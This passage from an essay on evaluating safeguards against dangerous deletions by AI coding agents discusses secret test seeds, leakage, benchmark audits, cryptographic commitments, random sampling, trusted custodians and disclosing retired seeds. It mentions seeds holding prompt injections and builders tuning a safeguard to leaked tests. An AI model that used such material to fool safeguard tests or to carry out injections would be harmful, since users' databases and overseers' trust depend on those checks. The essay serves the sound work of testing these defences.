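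A narrowing gap between the catch rates for public and secret seeds can mean that the safeguard has become better at recognising dangerous deletions in general, or that the secret seeds have leaked. Suppose a safeguard catches 95% of public seeds in both spring and autumn, but its catch rate for secret seeds rises from 70% to 88%. Testing it on new seeds of similar difficulty can separate the two explanations. If it catches only 70% of those, a leak is more likely.

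Official guidance on evaluating safeguards is less specific. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute recommends that outside parties gather or review the evidence. Its summary lists tests on existing datasets as a possible kind of evidence but gives no advice on keeping test items secret. A developer could therefore follow the five steps and still report a catch rate on prompts used to train the safeguard, unless an outside reviewer objected.

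### The case against secrecy

If nobody outside can see a test, readers have to trust the tester. A tester could choose seeds that suit one product, or drop unfavorable ones after seeing the results, and outsiders could not find out. Under AMTSO's principles, testers should publish how they chose their samples, partly so that others can judge the test. The problem is most serious when a company tests its own safeguard and advertises the score.

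Invalid seeds may also go unnoticed. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later had at least six software engineers examine each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. This audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Some tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, while others checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

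Outsiders could examine those problems because the benchmark was public. With a hidden test, only insiders can look for problems, and the people who wrote it may keep overlooking their own mistakes. But openness didn't lead to a quick repair here, since OpenAI published its audit 18 months after it released the benchmark.

Secrecy also makes a safeguard harder to fix. Development seeds solve much of this problem, but they don't help if a weakness appears only in the scored seeds. Customers then stay exposed while the tester keeps those seeds secret. If a scored seed reveals a dangerous gap, the tester should tell the builder immediately and retire that family of seeds, because protecting customers' databases matters more than saving the seeds for a future score.

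### Publishing the method

A tester can keep the seeds secret and still publish the definition of harm, the proportion of each kind of action, the scoring rules and a few examples. MLCommons publishes detailed hazard definitions and part of the practice set. The ARC Prize Foundation has a panel of three outside academics who review its scoring method, data security and publication rules, but not every result.

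Even a sound method can produce bad seeds, so people other than the writers need to check them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each task in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and at least two people solved each task in the final set. A safeguard tester could ask outside engineers to repeat its checks on each seed. But any reviewer could leak the seeds, so two or three careful reviewers are probably better than twenty.

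### Publishing a hash beforehand

A tester can also prove that the seeds did not change after the results came in. Before the round, the tester publishes a hash of the corpus, a value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Anyone who later receives the corpus can recompute the hash and check that it matches. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests sharing a hash this way when comparing two models on a private benchmark.

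It is more useful to publish a separate hash for each seed, because the tester can then reveal one seed without revealing the others. But a plain hash of a short command isn't safe. A builder could compute the hashes of thousands of likely deletion commands and look for a match. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the standard solution, a cryptographic commitment, which combines the message *m* with a random value ρ:

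$$\text{com}=\text{Commit}(m;\rho)$$

The tester publishes com and keeps *m* and ρ secret. A commitment must be *hiding*, meaning that com reveals nothing about the seed, and *binding*, meaning that the tester can't feasibly claim later that com stood for a different seed. To open the commitment, the tester reveals *m* and ρ, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

An auditor can then check a sample before the whole corpus becomes public. The tester must not choose the sample, and nobody should be able to predict it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a method from a NIST project that publishes random values at intervals. The tester first publishes a statement *S*, which here would contain all the commitments. A hash of *S* and the next random value *R* then determines which items to open.

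Suppose 20 of 200 seeds are invalid. If the auditor opens 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one invalid seed is about 89%. If only four are invalid, the chance is about 35%. A sample can therefore expose a badly made corpus, but it will often miss the mistakes when there are only a few. The tester can show the opened seeds to the auditor alone, so that the builder doesn't learn them.

Commitments don't prove that the seeds are good or that the tester kept them secret. A tester could commit to 200 useless seeds, or give a favoured builder a copy. The builder should also commit to the exact version of the safeguard before the test and prove that customers get the same one, which would guard against a case like Qihoo's. A builder who sees the seeds before committing can still change the safeguard to catch them.

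### Using an outside custodian

An independent custodian can draw the seeds for each round, hold them and run the test. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a version in which a trusted third party receives both the model and the benchmark, so neither owner has to show its material to the other. In another version, both owners send their encrypted material to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that decrypts it, runs the test and returns only the results.

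*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first live use of a similar system, which combines software rules with encrypted memory. The researchers, in partnership with the organisation AVERI, used it to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on MLCommons' private AILuminate prompts. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The researchers also used the system with Singapore's AI safety institute to test the model on private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

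This protects the seeds better than a promise to delete them, because the provider never receives a readable copy. It also takes more work, and everyone has to trust the hardware and software. To test a coding agent live, the custodian would have to put the agent's tools and a test database inside the protected environment. It would be simpler to run the safeguard on recorded sessions and check its verdict on the final command. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that someone ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data, could also help, but *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* notes that they take far more resources and still require a commitment to the data before the audit.

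A custodian who knows little about databases may not notice an invalid seed, and one who depends on the builder for income may not want to report a poor result, so independent reviewers and random checks are still useful.

### Disclosing seeds when they retire

When a seed leaves the scored pool, the tester can reveal it with its random value ρ and every version's verdict. The builder can then fix the misses, and outsiders can check the commitments and challenge bad seeds. AV-Comparatives lets vendors review their missed samples after a test. It also kept checking the samples itself during the review period and removed some before any vendor disputed them.

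Disclosure also lets testers correct old scores. Suppose a safeguard caught 120 of 200 seeds, a catch rate of 60%. Outsiders later show that 20 of the seeds were harmless and that the safeguard had blocked 5 of these. Without the 20 harmless seeds, it caught 115 of 180, or about 64%. The tester should correct the published rate and count the five blocked actions as false positives.

The tester has to retire the rest of the seed's family at the same time. Publishing a seed can help attackers if it contains a prompt injection that still works. The tester should therefore show retired seeds to the builder first, allow a fixed time for a fix, and then publish them even if the builder hasn't finished. Without a deadline, a builder could keep embarrassing misses hidden indefinitely.
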